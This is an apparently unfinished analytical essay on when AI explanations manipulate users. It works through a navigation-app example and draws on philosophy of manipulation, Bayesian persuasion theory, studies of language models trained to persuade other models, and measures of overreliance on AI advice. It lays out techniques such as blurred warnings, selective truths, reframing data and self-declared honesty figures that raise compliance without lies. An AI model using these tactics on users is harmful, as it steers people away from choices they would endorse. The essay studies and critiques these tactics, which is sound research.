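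The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has asked what must be hidden, since nobody knows every cause of their own decisions. Susser and colleagues reply that people rely on reasonable assumptions about why things are put in front of them. Smokers can guess why cigarette packets carry graphic warnings. If it turned out that the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to introduce the warnings to drive smokers to drink, the influence would have been hidden in the relevant sense. Drivers presumably assume that an app chooses routes for their benefit. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) says he trusts navigation apps so blindly that an app could easily send him past particular billboards or restaurants.

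Klenk's 2021 paper collects cases of open manipulation. In one, from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. She may know exactly what he is doing. Susser and colleagues deny that such open pressure is manipulation. They argue that her father has coerced her if she cannot resist the pressure, and that otherwise she has acted on a bad reason. Another of Klenk's objections to requiring that manipulation be hidden is harder to answer. Under that requirement, a car salesman's trick stops being manipulation once the customer sees through it, which makes the customer partly responsible for preventing it. By the same reasoning, a navigation company could publish its weights on a help page and blame drivers for not reading it.

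Other accounts emphasise the weaknesses that a manipulator exploits. The Stanford entry cites Joel Rudinow, who in 1978 defined manipulation as influencing someone by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. It also cites Robert Noggle, who thinks that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, emotions or attention fall short of an ideal. A belief falls short if it is false, and attention falls short if too much of it goes to something that matters little to the choice. This describes fairly well what an app might do by constantly mentioning minutes saved. But while a false travel time is wrong whatever the driver wants, how much attention time deserves relative to scenery depends on her tastes, which the app may be changing.

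In Klenk's own view, manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and does not care whether his method reveals any reasons for it. Klenk relates this to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth. Indifference to reasons is broader, since a company could check that every sentence in its app was true and still choose which ones to show purely by how many drivers obeyed them. Klenk admits that "revealing reasons" needs a more exact definition, and that all generative AI might count as manipulative under his criterion, which would be of little help to anyone trying to build an acceptable system.

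Tarsney proposes to treat an AI's statement as manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse with all the relevant information and enough time to think. This test depends on the statement's effects, so it avoids the question of whether software has intentions. It also makes the user's own judgement the standard, so developers can't excuse deception by saying it was for her own good. But if an explanation has changed her values, we still have to decide whether to use her judgement from before or after the change.

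### Four hard cases

The four main accounts often agree about lies. They come apart over explanations that contain nothing false.

| Explanation | Bypasses reason? | Hidden influence? | Exploits a weakness? | Indifferent to reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True but selective | No | Yes, if someone meant to conceal why those facts were chosen | Yes, if it draws too much attention to time | Yes, if acceptance was the only aim |
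| Sincere, from a system with a wrong objective | No | No | No | No |
| Fluent, though nobody designed it to persuade | Only if she accepts it without thought | No, because nobody intended to hide anything | Yes, if she mistakes polish for accuracy | Yes, if the wording survived only because it worked |
| A good argument that changes her values | Only if any appeal to feeling counts | No | No | No |

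A true but selective explanation might mention that the motorway is 20 minutes faster and leave out the weight the app gives to scenery. Selection alone cannot make it manipulative, because every useful explanation leaves things out, including the rescue robot's minimal ones. The Stanford entry allows that a purely informational message might be manipulative because of which information it includes, and Jones and Bergen suggest that there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion in such cases. The reason for the selection seems to matter most. An engineer who mentions only time because she thinks drivers care about little else is mistaken about drivers. If she knows they care about scenery and leaves it out to get them to comply, both Susser and Klenk would have grounds to object.

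Suppose the app openly gives both the time saved and the low value it puts on the lost scenery. The weight of 1 is a programmer's bad guess, but the explanation is sincere and complete. None of the four accounts counts this as manipulation, and I think they are right, though a driver who defers to the app's judgement will still have a worse trip. Tarsney's criterion does count it as manipulation if it leads her away from the route she would endorse on reflection. The criterion is useful as a warning about the outcome, but it puts an honest mistake in the same category as deliberate deception.

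The verdict changes if the app does not disclose its weight. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a paper on chatbots, describes manipulation as covert optimisation for an objective that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect. That definition covers a driver who assumes that the app's weight reflects her tastes, even if the app's builders meant no harm. Disclosing the bad weight would make it no longer covert, but would not correct it.

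Some explanations persuade people even though nobody designed them to. In 2022 Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its chatbot LaMDA used discriminatory language, and he became convinced that it was sentient, which Google had not intended. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, use this case to argue that a definition of AI persuasion should not require intent. Susser and colleagues do require intent for manipulation, because they think accidental influences don't undermine a person's sense that her decisions are her own.

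That requirement looks less reasonable when software selects the wording. Suppose a company's software tries 50 explanations of the motorway route and keeps the one that gets the most drivers to comply. Nobody at the company may have read it. Klenk counts cases like this as manipulation, because the explanation is chosen to produce compliance and any reasons it reveals are incidental. Carroll and colleagues offer a way to look for something like intent in the system itself. If the system adapts its behaviour to maintain or increase its influence on a person, that influence is probably not accidental.

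The last case is an argument that rightly changes someone's mind. The app tells the driver that the coast road runs through a village where traffic keeps people awake, and asks her to imagine living there. She had cared only about her own trip, but she comes to care about the villagers' sleep for its own sake. Her objective has changed, partly through an appeal to her feelings. The Stanford entry points out that appeals to the Golden Rule often work this way and that it is hard to believe they are all manipulative. A change in values therefore does not prove manipulation. The same words would look more like manipulation if the motorway's owner had paid for them and did not care whether the villagers slept.

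### Three diagnostic tests

These verdicts often depend on why a system gave an explanation, and the explanation's text does not show this. Three counterfactual questions can help analyse a case, but they are not established measurements.

*Would the app give the same explanation if its objective were reversed?* A literal reversal would make the app look for slow, ugly roads, so it is more useful to imagine changing a weight enough to flip the ranking, such as from 1 to 5. The map stays the same, so if the app mentions a five-minute delay on the coast road when it favours the motorway, it should also mention it when it favours the coast. If it doesn't, it is picking facts to suit its recommendation. Klenk suggests a related comparison between a system's actual output and what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons.

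This test wrongly penalises honest disclosures such as "a point of scenery counts as one minute", which have to change when the weight does. It therefore works best on claims about the roads. Another flaw is that empty phrases such as "this is the best route for you" pass the test, because an app could attach them to any route.

*Does the new preference disappear when the driver learns that the stated fact is no longer true?* A driver who stays on the motorway after the roadworks end may be giving scenery less weight than before, but she may also doubt the news. With a scenery weight of 3, an expected lingering delay of only 12 minutes would give the coast road a score of −42, below the motorway's −40. Or she may have found in the meantime that she likes the motorway.

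A preference that vanishes does not show that the app acted properly either. If the app had invented the roadworks, the driver's preference would disappear just as quickly when she found out. A shift in weights that lasts only while the app's message is on the screen could also go unnoticed. And a preference may survive for good reasons. The driver might still care about the villagers after learning that they have moved their bedrooms to the back of the house.

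*Would an equally fluent case for the other option have worked as well?* According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), evidence in rational persuasion persuades a person only if it withstands her scrutiny. The philosopher Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford entry, thinks a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason will do if it works. Suppose half of a large group of drivers would take the motorway without any explanation. A polished case for the motorway raises the share to 70%, and an equally polished case for the coast lowers it to 30%, which suggests that the drivers follow whichever case they read.

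The drivers may still be reasoning well, since each case could contain true facts that were new to them, and someone who hears only one side has reason to move towards it. Giving drivers both cases, in varying order, would be more informative. Unequal effects do not prove good reasoning either, because a photograph of the sea may be more attractive than one of a motorway. It is also hard to establish that two texts are equally fluent, and an average over many drivers does not show what moved any one of them.

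An app that openly applies the wrong weight can pass all three tests. It reports the same facts about the roads whatever weight it uses. A driver who deferred to it will keep taking the motorway until somebody tells her that the weight was a programmer's guess, and then she will go back to the coast. While she still trusts the app, even a well-written case for the coast might not change her mind.

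## What a sender can achieve by choosing what to reveal

An app can tell a driver only the truth and still win her agreement by choosing which truths to tell and when. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that this often works even when the person being persuaded knows about it and can discount what she hears. In their model, a sender chooses what information to reveal, without lying. A receiver, who knows exactly what the sender is trying to do, updates her beliefs by the rules of probability and then acts in her own interest.

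### The prosecutor and the judge

Their leading example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she minds both kinds of mistake equally, so she convicts if guilt seems at least as likely as innocence. Both start out believing the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, so without further evidence the judge acquits.

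The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which tests to run, and he must by law report the full result. A perfect investigation would get him a conviction 30% of the time. He gets more convictions with a flawed one that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and also does so 3/7 of the time when the defendant is innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant it incriminates is as likely to be guilty as innocent, which is enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60 of the 100 even though she knows that only 30 are guilty.

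The investigation doesn't make her verdicts more accurate. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

In the general model, ω stands for the state of the world, such as guilt or innocence. The prior μ₀(ω) is the probability that both parties give to each state at the start. The sender commits to a signal rule π(*s* | ω), which fixes the probability of each message *s* in each state. The receiver sees the rule and the message and forms a posterior, her updated belief, by Bayes's rule:

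μₛ(ω) = π(*s* | ω) μ₀(ω) / Σ π(*s* | ω′) μ₀(ω′), with the sum taken over all states ω′

She then picks the action *a* that maximises her expected utility *u*(*a*, ω). The sender gets *v*(*a*, ω).

Bayes's rule limits the sender because the average of the posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, must equal the prior. The judge ends up at 0.5 in 60% of cases and at 0 in the other 40%, so the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this is the only limit, so some signal rule can produce any distribution of posteriors whose average equals the prior.

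### Roadworks on one day in five

The driver's choice of route has the same structure. Her scenery weight is 3, so the motorway is worth −40 to her, and the coast road is worth −30 on a clear day and −60 when there are roadworks. If the chance of roadworks is 0.2, the coast road is worth on average

0.8 × (−30) + 0.2 × (−60) = −36

Without further news, she takes it. When she thinks roadworks have probability *p*, the coast road is worth −30 − 30*p*, which falls to −40 at *p* = 1/3. From that point on she takes the motorway. (The theory assumes that she does what the sender prefers when she is exactly indifferent. A designer who doubted this could aim slightly above 1/3.)

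Now suppose the app knows each morning whether there are roadworks, and its makers want as many drivers as possible to accept the motorway. They publish a rule that the app shows "possible delays on the coast road" on every day with roadworks and on half of the clear days.

Of every 100 days, 20 have roadworks, and she sees a warning on all of them. She also sees one on 40 of the 80 clear days. When she sees a warning, the chance of roadworks is therefore 20/60, or 1/3, which is just high enough for her to take the motorway. On the remaining 40 days she sees no warning, knows the road is clear and drives along the sea.

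She now accepts the motorway with probability 0.6 instead of 0. Her expected value is

0.6 × (−40) + 0.4 × (−30) = −36

which is what she had without the app. If the app warned her only when there were roadworks, she would get 0.2 × (−40) + 0.8 × (−30) = −32.

| What the app does | Chance that she takes the motorway | Her expected value (*w* = 3) | Expected value by the app's formula (*w* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
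| Never warns | 0 | −36 | −56 |
| Warns only when there are roadworks | 0.2 | −32 | −48 |
| Also warns on half of the clear days | 0.6 | −36 | −44 |
| Warns every day | 0 | −36 | −56 |

The last column shows her trips' scores under the app's own weight of 1. The blurred warning is also the best available rule by that standard. A designer who believes scenery is worth little therefore has the same reason to blur warnings as one who is paid for each accepted route.

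By Tarsney's test, the warnings are manipulative on 40 of the 60 days the app gives one, because on those days the driver would have chosen the coast if she had known everything the app knew. Still, it isn't obvious that she has a complaint. The rule is public, so the influence isn't hidden, and on average she does as well as she would without the app.

### The concave envelope

The app's makers cannot gain by warning on more than half of the clear days. If the app warned on 60% of them, the probability of roadworks given a warning would be 20/68, or 0.29, and she would ignore every warning. If it warned on fewer than half, they would lose acceptances.

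Kamenica and Gentzkow found a way to read the best rule off a graph. Let *v̂*(μ) be the sender's expected payoff when the receiver holds belief μ and acts on it. For makers who count acceptances, *v̂* is a step: 0 while the driver puts the chance of roadworks below 1/3, and 1 from there up. Now stretch a string tightly over the top of the step. It rises in a straight line from 0 at μ = 0 to 1 at μ = 1/3 and then runs flat. This string is the concave envelope, *V*(μ), the lowest concave curve that never falls below *v̂*. (A concave curve never sags below a straight line between two of its points.) The theorem says that

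best payoff the sender can get = max E[*v̂*(μ)] over all posteriors that average to μ₀ = *V*(μ₀)

For the driver, *V*(μ) = 3μ for μ up to 1/3, so *V*(0.2) = 0.6. The string touches the step at 0 and 1/3, which are the beliefs she can hold under the best rule.

The sender gains from persuasion exactly when *V*(μ₀) is greater than *v̂*(μ₀). Revealing nothing is optimal if *v̂* is concave, and revealing everything is optimal if it is convex. When *v̂* is a step function like the driver's, which is neither, the best rule leaves the receiver certain that she is right whenever she takes the action the sender likes least, as the driver is on days without a warning. She is only just willing to take the action he wants.

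Partial disclosure is common when people choose between a few options, but not universal. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist can fund a study to influence a politician, who can set a policy anywhere on a scale. The lobbyist's preferred policy is a weighted average of the truly best policy, with weight α, and a fixed target of his own. However extreme that target is, he should commission a fully revealing study if α is above 1/2 and no study if it is below 1/2.

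Economists treat this as one case of information design, the study of how someone can influence others' choices purely by controlling what they learn. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) describes Bayesian persuasion as the case with a single receiver and a better-informed designer. It contrasts the field with mechanism design, in which the designer can also control outcomes, for instance through prices or penalties. An app that charged a toll on the coast road would be using mechanism design.

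They also explain why a designer can simply recommend actions without giving reasons. Each message leads the receiver to take some action, so he can replace the message with a recommendation to take that action, and she will still want to follow it. The app could show "take the motorway" on the same 60 days and get the same result. With many receivers, a public message is best if the designer wants them all to do the same thing, and private messages are best otherwise. A company that wanted to spread drivers over several roads would send each of them a separate recommendation.

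### A driver who is unsure of her own taste

Nothing in the calculation depends on roadworks. It needs only a coast road that is worth −30 in one case and −60 in another.

Suppose the roads are always clear, but the driver is new to the area and does not know how much she will enjoy the sea. With probability 0.2 she is indifferent to it, so *w* = 0 and the coast road is worth −60. Otherwise *w* = 3 and the coast road is worth −30. The app can identify which kind of driver she is from data on thousands of similar people. It shows the message "the coast road may not be for you" to everyone with *w* = 0 and to half of those with *w* = 3. A driver who sees the message puts the chance that she is indifferent to the sea at 1/3 and takes the motorway. Overall, she accepts the motorway with probability 0.6 and gets −36 on average. She would get −32 if the app always revealed her value of *w*.

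Her estimate of her own weight starts at 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. The discouraging message lowers it to 2, the weight at which she is indifferent between the two roads, and silence raises it to 3. The average is still 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4.

Kamenica and Gentzkow give a commercial version, in which the unknown state is how well a product suits a customer's taste. A firm decides how much she can find out, for example by setting the length of a test drive or the features in a trial version. The best trial for the firm splits customers into those who are sure the product isn't for them and those who are just keen enough to buy. A car salesman might advise some people against a model, because this makes his encouragement more credible to the rest.

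A driver who took the motorway because of reported roadworks can find out later whether there were any. But if she took it because she wrongly believes that she is indifferent to the sea, she can discover her mistake only by driving along the sea, and the message has given her a reason not to.

### Where the theory stops

In both versions, the driver's utility function is fixed before the sender does anything. She learns a number that goes into it, such as the delay or her own enjoyment, but the way these numbers are turned into a score doesn't change. Kamenica and Gentzkow rule out any effect of the sender on the receiver's payoffs. They distinguish persuasion, which changes only what a person believes, from incentives, which change how much she gains from an action. The theory therefore covers factual updates and learning about one's own tastes, but not changes in basic values.

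The app could persuade only 60% of drivers because beliefs have to average to the prior, but no such rule applies to wants. If constant talk of minutes saved lowered every driver's actual weight from 3 to 1, all of them would take the motorway, including those who knew for certain that the coast road was clear.

It also suggests a check. Suppose a large group of drivers estimate their own weights at 2.4 on average before using an app, and at 1.5 afterwards. If their first estimates were right on average, honest learning cannot explain the drop, because upward revisions should balance downward ones. A change in what they want is one possible explanation. But the first estimates may not have been right on average. Newcomers may overestimate how much they will enjoy the sea, and then accurate information would lower the average too.

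A modeller can get round the limit by describing any change of taste as a discovery. He adds "her true weight" to the list of unknown states and says that the app revealed it to be 1. This is mathematically valid, but it assumes that she had a true weight before the app's message, which is exactly what someone disputes by saying that the app changed her.

### Commitment, rationality and the prior

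The driver is never worse off for having the app because she can always ignore it. This guarantee depends on assumptions that real software may not satisfy.

The sender must commit to his rule before he learns the state. Even on a clear morning, the app's makers want it to warn her. If they can decide each day whether it does, and she knows this, she will expect a warning every day and learn nothing from it, so acceptance falls back to 0. Commitment therefore helps the sender, and Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other way of communicating with a rational receiver would give him more.

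They think commitment is realistic in many settings. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Brady v. Maryland* that prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused. Medical journals accept only trials that researchers registered in advance. Schools fix their grading schemes before exams. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) treats deploying a language model as a commitment, because its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, are fixed and expensive to change. The paper adds that this fits less well as AI agents come to remember and adapt between conversations.

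A sender can also commit to a rule without the user knowing what it is. Few drivers could say how often their app warns them about a clear road. Suppose our driver believes the published rule, but the app warns her every day. She takes the motorway every time and gets −40, which is 4 worse than having no app. The app is then deceiving her, and the theory's reassuring result no longer applies.

A wrong prior can do similar damage without any false statement about the rule. Suppose the true chance of roadworks is 0.05, but she still thinks it is 0.2. The app follows its published rule exactly. It warns her on 52.5% of days, and she obeys because each warning raises her estimate of the chance of roadworks to 1/3. She gets −35.25 on average, but would have got −31.5 by ignoring the app and always taking the coast road. The app's makers could have corrected her belief about how common roadworks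 are, but they do better by not correcting it.

A receiver benefits from having her own information, and Bergemann and Morris stress that a designer has less influence over people who have it. Suppose that on half of all days, chosen at random, the driver hears an accurate traffic report on the radio. The blurred warning now affects her only on the other half. She takes the motorway with probability 0.4 instead of 0.6, and her expected value rises from −36 to −34.

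Given how people treat advice from machines, the least realistic assumption is that she updates correctly. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest using the theory as a benchmark, since persuasion that systematically harms its audience may indicate limited rationality.

### Persuading with an interpretation

A sender with nothing new to reveal can still influence a receiver. Estate agents who say that a neighbourhood is expensive because of its schools are interpreting prices that the buyer can already see. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) study this kind of influence in *Using Models to Persuade*. Their persuader proposes a "model", an account of how past data relate to what the receiver wants to predict. The receiver adopts it if it makes the data more probable than her existing account does.

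In their example, an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor initially treats every chance of success from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the same chance applied to all five companies, the sixth has a 57% chance of success. The entrepreneur says that he changed after the second failure, so only the last three count, which raises the estimate to 80%. His account also fits the record better, giving it a probability of 8.3%, compared with 1.7% if his chance of success never changed. The investor is therefore persuaded, even if the entrepreneur didn't actually change.

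The app can influence the driver in the same way. Suppose she too starts with no idea how often there are roadworks. On her last five trips, the coast road was clear four times, then had roadworks. If the chance of roadworks has been the same throughout, she should put it at 2/7, or 0.29, and stay on the coast road. Without giving her any new facts about the road, the app suggests that conditions have changed and only the latest trip is relevant. She then puts the chance at 2/3 and takes the motorway. The data have a probability of 1/30 under her account and 1/10 under the app's, so by the rule in the theory she prefers the app's.

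Persuaders of this kind face a trade-off, because an account that makes the data unsurprising also gives people little reason to change their minds. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of a basketball player who makes a single free throw. A persuader can't present this as a sign that he is the next LeBron James, because ordinary players make free throws all the time. Persuaders have more room when the true account fits the data badly, as it does when outcomes are mostly chance. More data can then make the problem worse, because persuaders can choose from more points in a longer record at which to claim that everything changed.

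Unlike the judge, these receivers can end up worse off on average. Schwartzstein and Sunderam split the effect of persuasion into the benefit of moving from the receiver's own account to the true one, and the effect of then moving from the true account to the persuader's. Theories of disclosure usually deal with the first part, while the second is framing. A watchdog who tells the receiver the truth does not necessarily protect her from framing, because a false account may fit the data better than the true one.

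These results assume that receivers judge an account only by how well it fits the data. Receivers don't invent accounts of their own or ask why the persuader, having seen the data, chose this one. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that the main results survive when receivers hold biased persuaders to a stricter standard. The theory is troubling for an app that explains a person's tastes to her. Her past ratings of scenic trips are few and noisy, she has no statistical theory of them, and "you used to like the coast, but lately you prefer to get there" may fit them very well.

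### Competing senders

A second app might undo the first one's effect. Suppose a tourist board runs one that favours the coast road. When the first app issues its blurred warning, the tourist board's app can tell the driver which days are clear, and she goes back to the coast road on all of those days. Whenever she is left in doubt, one of the two apps can gain by telling her the truth, so the only stable outcome is full disclosure, which gives her −32.

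If both apps favour the motorway, neither has a reason to say more, and she stays at −36. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) show that competition can, in general, increase or reduce what senders reveal. They identify a condition on the signals available to each sender that guarantees the senders reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded. In Au and Kawai's (2020) *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*, senders compete for a receiver's custom by disclosing the quality of what they offer. Each reveals more as the number of rivals grows, but they reveal everything only in the limit of infinitely many. In the laboratory study *Competition in Persuasion An Experiment* (2021), adding a second sender increased the information revealed and the receiver's payoff, but did not bring full disclosure.

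Collina and colleagues apply this idea to AI. They ask whether a user can get the benefit of a perfectly aligned model from several models that all have the wrong objective. Their condition is that some weighted average of the models' objectives comes close to hers. In symbols, there are non-negative weights λᵢ that sum to 1, a constant *c* and a small error ε such that for every action *a* and state *y*

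|Σ λᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε

where *U*ᵢ is the objective of model *i* and *u* is the user's. Apps with scenery weights of 1 and 5 satisfy this exactly for our driver, since they average to 3. Apps with weights of 1 and 2 do not. Collina and colleagues imagine a doctor who consults several medical AIs, each of which slightly favours one drug company's products. If every company has its own AI, the biases cancel out.

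In one version of their model, each provider commits to a way of conversing and the user then picks the single provider that serves her best. In any equilibrium, meaning a situation in which no provider can gain by changing its behaviour alone, her expected utility is within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned model would give her. The proof is short:

1. Suppose she gets less than that. Any provider could then switch to the behaviour of a perfectly aligned model, and she would choose it.
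2. In equilibrium no provider wants to do this, so the switch would not raise any provider's utility.
3. It would therefore not raise the weighted average of their utilities either.
4. That average tracks her own utility to within ε, so the switch could raise her utility by at most 2ε. This contradicts the first step.

She does not need to know the weights. The same bound holds when she talks to all the models instead of choosing one, provided she could have learned which action was best from a single aligned model.

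The providers have to respond to each other, though. Collina and colleagues give a courtroom example in which guilt has probability 2/3 and the judge's utility is the sum of the prosecutor's and the defence lawyer's. Each lawyer plans as if he were the only source. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer uses a blurred signal that gets half of the guilty defendants acquitted. The judge gets a utility of 5/3, but would have got 2 with full information.

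They also tested whether such averages exist. They had a language model rate 1,000 moral scenarios from one prompt, treated the answers as the user's values, and produced 100 imperfect imitations by rewording the prompt. The best weighted combination had about 52% less error than the best single imitation. When the target was average human ratings of films, the best combination had over 70% less error, but a plain average did worse than the best single imitation, so the weights matter. The researchers also simulated small games in which up to six providers competed, and adding a second provider usually helped the user considerably.

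This is good evidence that a mixture of flawed objectives can be much better than the individual objectives. It is weaker evidence about actual markets, where providers may never reach equilibrium and users don't respond perfectly, as Collina and colleagues acknowledge. The condition also fails when providers share a bias. If every navigation company undervalues scenery because minutes are easier to measure, no average of their objectives will give scenery a weight of 3, however many companies compete.

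Competition between interpretations, by contrast, teaches the receiver little, according to Schwartzstein and Sunderam. Rival persuaders push each other towards accounts that fit the data too well, and these accounts leave her beliefs close to what they were before she saw the data.

### When companies explain their decisions

Some researchers have used strategic models to study explanations from AI systems directly. In Vo, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Learning with Local Explanations as Feedback*, the sender is a company that makes decisions about people, such as a car insurer. The insurer tells a customer her predicted accident cost, which sets her premium, and explains the prediction. She may then change something, for example by taking a driving course. Her utility is

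−(prediction after the change + cost of the change)

The insurer gives her a local explanation instead of its full formula. The explanation describes how the prediction works for someone like her, and she acts on it as if it were the formula. Suppose it suggests that a course costing 200 euros will cut her premium by 300 euros, but the actual cut is 100 euros. If she takes the course, she loses 100 euros.

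Vo and colleagues show what an explanation must do to rule this out for every customer, whatever her costs. It must not exaggerate the reduction from any change that would really lower the prediction. If it also never exaggerates the reduction from any other change, she is safe. Popular methods that score the importance of each feature are not designed for this, since they describe a prediction and not what would happen if she changed something.

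In a simpler form of explanation, the insurer recommends one specific change and states the prediction that would follow. For example, it tells the customer that taking the course will lower the premium by 100. The customer compares 100 with 200 and declines. Vo and colleagues prove that such recommendations are enough to avoid harm, under a further assumption about how alike customers are. They compare the result to the argument that an information designer need only recommend actions.

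"Harm" here means that a user ends up worse off than if she had done nothing. The driver with the blurred warnings meets this low standard at −36. A recommendation with an accurate forecast protects the customer from a bad purchase, but it doesn't help her find a better option that the insurer left out, or see that the formula is unreasonable. Vo and colleagues also show that explanations tailored to each person serve the company's aims at least as well as a single explanation for everyone, because they give the company finer control over how people respond.

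An AI's advice can be more persuasive when it withholds all its reasons. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution and Persuasion*, distinguish two reasons why an AI and a doctor might disagree about a scan. The AI may have noticed a spot that the doctor missed, or both may have seen it and judged its importance differently. A missed spot is the more convincing reason. If the AI shows its evidence, the doctor can tell which reason applies, and may dismiss the advice when the difference is only one of judgement. If the AI gives only its verdict, she can't rule out that she missed a spot.

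Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a doctor treats a patient when she puts the chance of disease at 0.5 or higher. When the AI reports disease, she would put the chance at 0.7 if it had seen something she missed and at 0.4 if it had merely judged the same spot differently. If the AI shows its evidence, she follows it only in the first case. If she sees only its verdict and thinks the two cases equally likely, her estimate is 0.55 and she follows it in both. As with the warnings about roadworks, the stronger cases raise the average enough for people to act on the weaker ones too. The effect is larger for doctors who know that they often miss things.

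A doctor who cared only about accuracy could not gain from seeing less of the AI's reasoning. Li and colleagues find a benefit because the doctors in their model also care about their reputations. Skilled doctors tend to trust their own judgement, so weaker ones ignore the AI to look skilled. When the AI hides its reasons, skilled doctors follow it more often, and weaker ones can then follow it without looking unskilled. Hidden reasons can also prompt a doctor to gather more evidence of her own. These results come from a model of idealised doctors, not from observing real ones. The disagreements in the model are only about what a scan shows, not about what is good for the patient. A driver who hears only "take the motorway", with no reason given, may assume that the app knows about roadworks when it has simply given the sea a low weight.

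Legislators might respond by requiring full explanations. *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) models two companies that sell an AI-based product, such as loans, and compete on quality, price and explanation. In their model, mandatory explanations often benefit society, but requiring companies to explain everything can leave both companies and consumers worse off. Explanations make a product more valuable, and companies can capture part of that value by raising prices. If companies can choose how much to explain, they can serve customers with different tastes and avoid price wars. The published version concludes that flexible policies do better than either full transparency or no regulation.

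This is a fair warning about markets, but it has little bearing on whether an explanation misleads anyone. Customers in the model enjoy explanations the way they enjoy quality, but don't use them to discover that a lender's formula is faulty. That use may be the best reason to require explanations.

### Language models as senders

A chatbot can choose its words for each listener, so it has far more signals than a route planner with one warning. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) tested how well language models use them. They took controversial claims from online debates, told one model to move another towards a given position, and measured how far the second model's stated position shifted. Stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 produced larger shifts towards the given position and adapted what they disclosed during the conversation. After trial-and-error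 training that rewarded successful persuasion, a small model with 3 billion parameters performed comparably to much larger ones.

The receivers in these tests were language models too. Cheng and You asked 45 people to read 149 of the conversations, and their judgements suggested that the receiving model's position shifted in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. This supports using a model as a stand-in for a person, but nobody measured whether the arguments would have changed the 45 readers' own views.

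*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of commitment, which arises because a chatbot's user has no published rule to consult. In its method, the persuader describes its own honesty as part of the pitch. A car seller might say that if the car is bad, the buyer should assume there is an 80% chance that he is lying about it. The buyer can use that figure to calculate how much the seller's praise should count. If half of such cars are good, the praise raises the chance that this one is good from 50% to about 56%.

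The method worked well on other language models. When the researchers supplied the relevant probabilities and payoffs, GPT-5 persuaded its listeners 98% of the time with a version that spelled out the calculation, compared with 63% for a simple appeal. When the models had to work out these numbers themselves, an everyday version without explicit sums succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 83% for the simple appeal. Training a model with only 0.6 billion parameters on about 1,700 successful conversations raised its success rate on the first task from 51% to 95%.

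He and his colleagues attribute the gains to real Bayesian reasoning by the listener, but that reasoning starts from a figure the seller supplied. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory, the receiver can trust the rule because the sender has committed to it. The car buyer has only the seller's word for the 80%, and a seller who lies about every bad car could quote the same number.

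## How explanations lead people to follow wrong advice

In the theory of persuasion, a rational receiver gives every message the weight it deserves. Researchers have tested how close people come to this when the message is advice from an AI. They typically give someone a question with a known answer, show her the AI's recommendation with or without an explanation, and check whether her final answer is correct. Explanations tend to make people follow the AI more often, including when it is wrong.

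### Measuring overreliance

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) defines overreliance as agreeing with an AI when it is wrong. The paper measures it as the share of wrong recommendations that people accept, so someone who accepts eight out of ten has an overreliance of 80%. Underreliance is not accepting a correct recommendation.

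These rates are easy to calculate, but they depend on whether the advice turned out to be right, which people don't know when they decide. Suppose an app is right nine times out of ten and a driver knows nothing about the roads. She should follow it every time, but her overreliance would be 100% because she would follow all of its wrong advice. Some agreement is also accidental. A person who guesses at random among four options will pick the AI's wrong answer a quarter of the time.

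Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a measure that avoids both problems. They consider only the cases in which the person's own first answer differs from the AI's, and define her reliance level as

γ = Pr(she chooses the AI's answer | the AI's answer differs from her own)

They compare this with the reliance level of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and both answers and knows how likely each answer is to be right. A person overrelies if her γ is higher than the ideal decision-maker's and underrelies if it is lower.

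Suppose that on 100 days, a driver and her app disagree about which of two roads is faster. On the 50 ordinary days, the app is right 40 times. On the other 50, a local event isn't in the app's data, and the app is right only 10 times. Ideally, she would follow the app on the ordinary days and her own judgement on the rest. Instead, she follows the app on 60 days, 30 of each kind.

| How the driver uses the app | Days she is right |
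|---|---|
| Never follows it, or always does | 50 |
| Follows it only on the 50 ordinary days | 80 |
| Follows it on 60 days, including all the ordinary ones | 74 |
| Follows it on 60 days, 30 of each kind | 50 |

She is right on 30 fewer days than the ideal driver. Only 6 of these come from following the app too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 24 come from following it on the wrong days, which they call discrimination loss. They divide both by the most she could have gained from combining the two sources, which is also 30 days here, to get 0.2 and 0.8. Telling her to trust the app less would not help, because if she followed it on 50 days, 25 of each kind, she would still be right on only 50.

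### Reviews, law school questions and mazes

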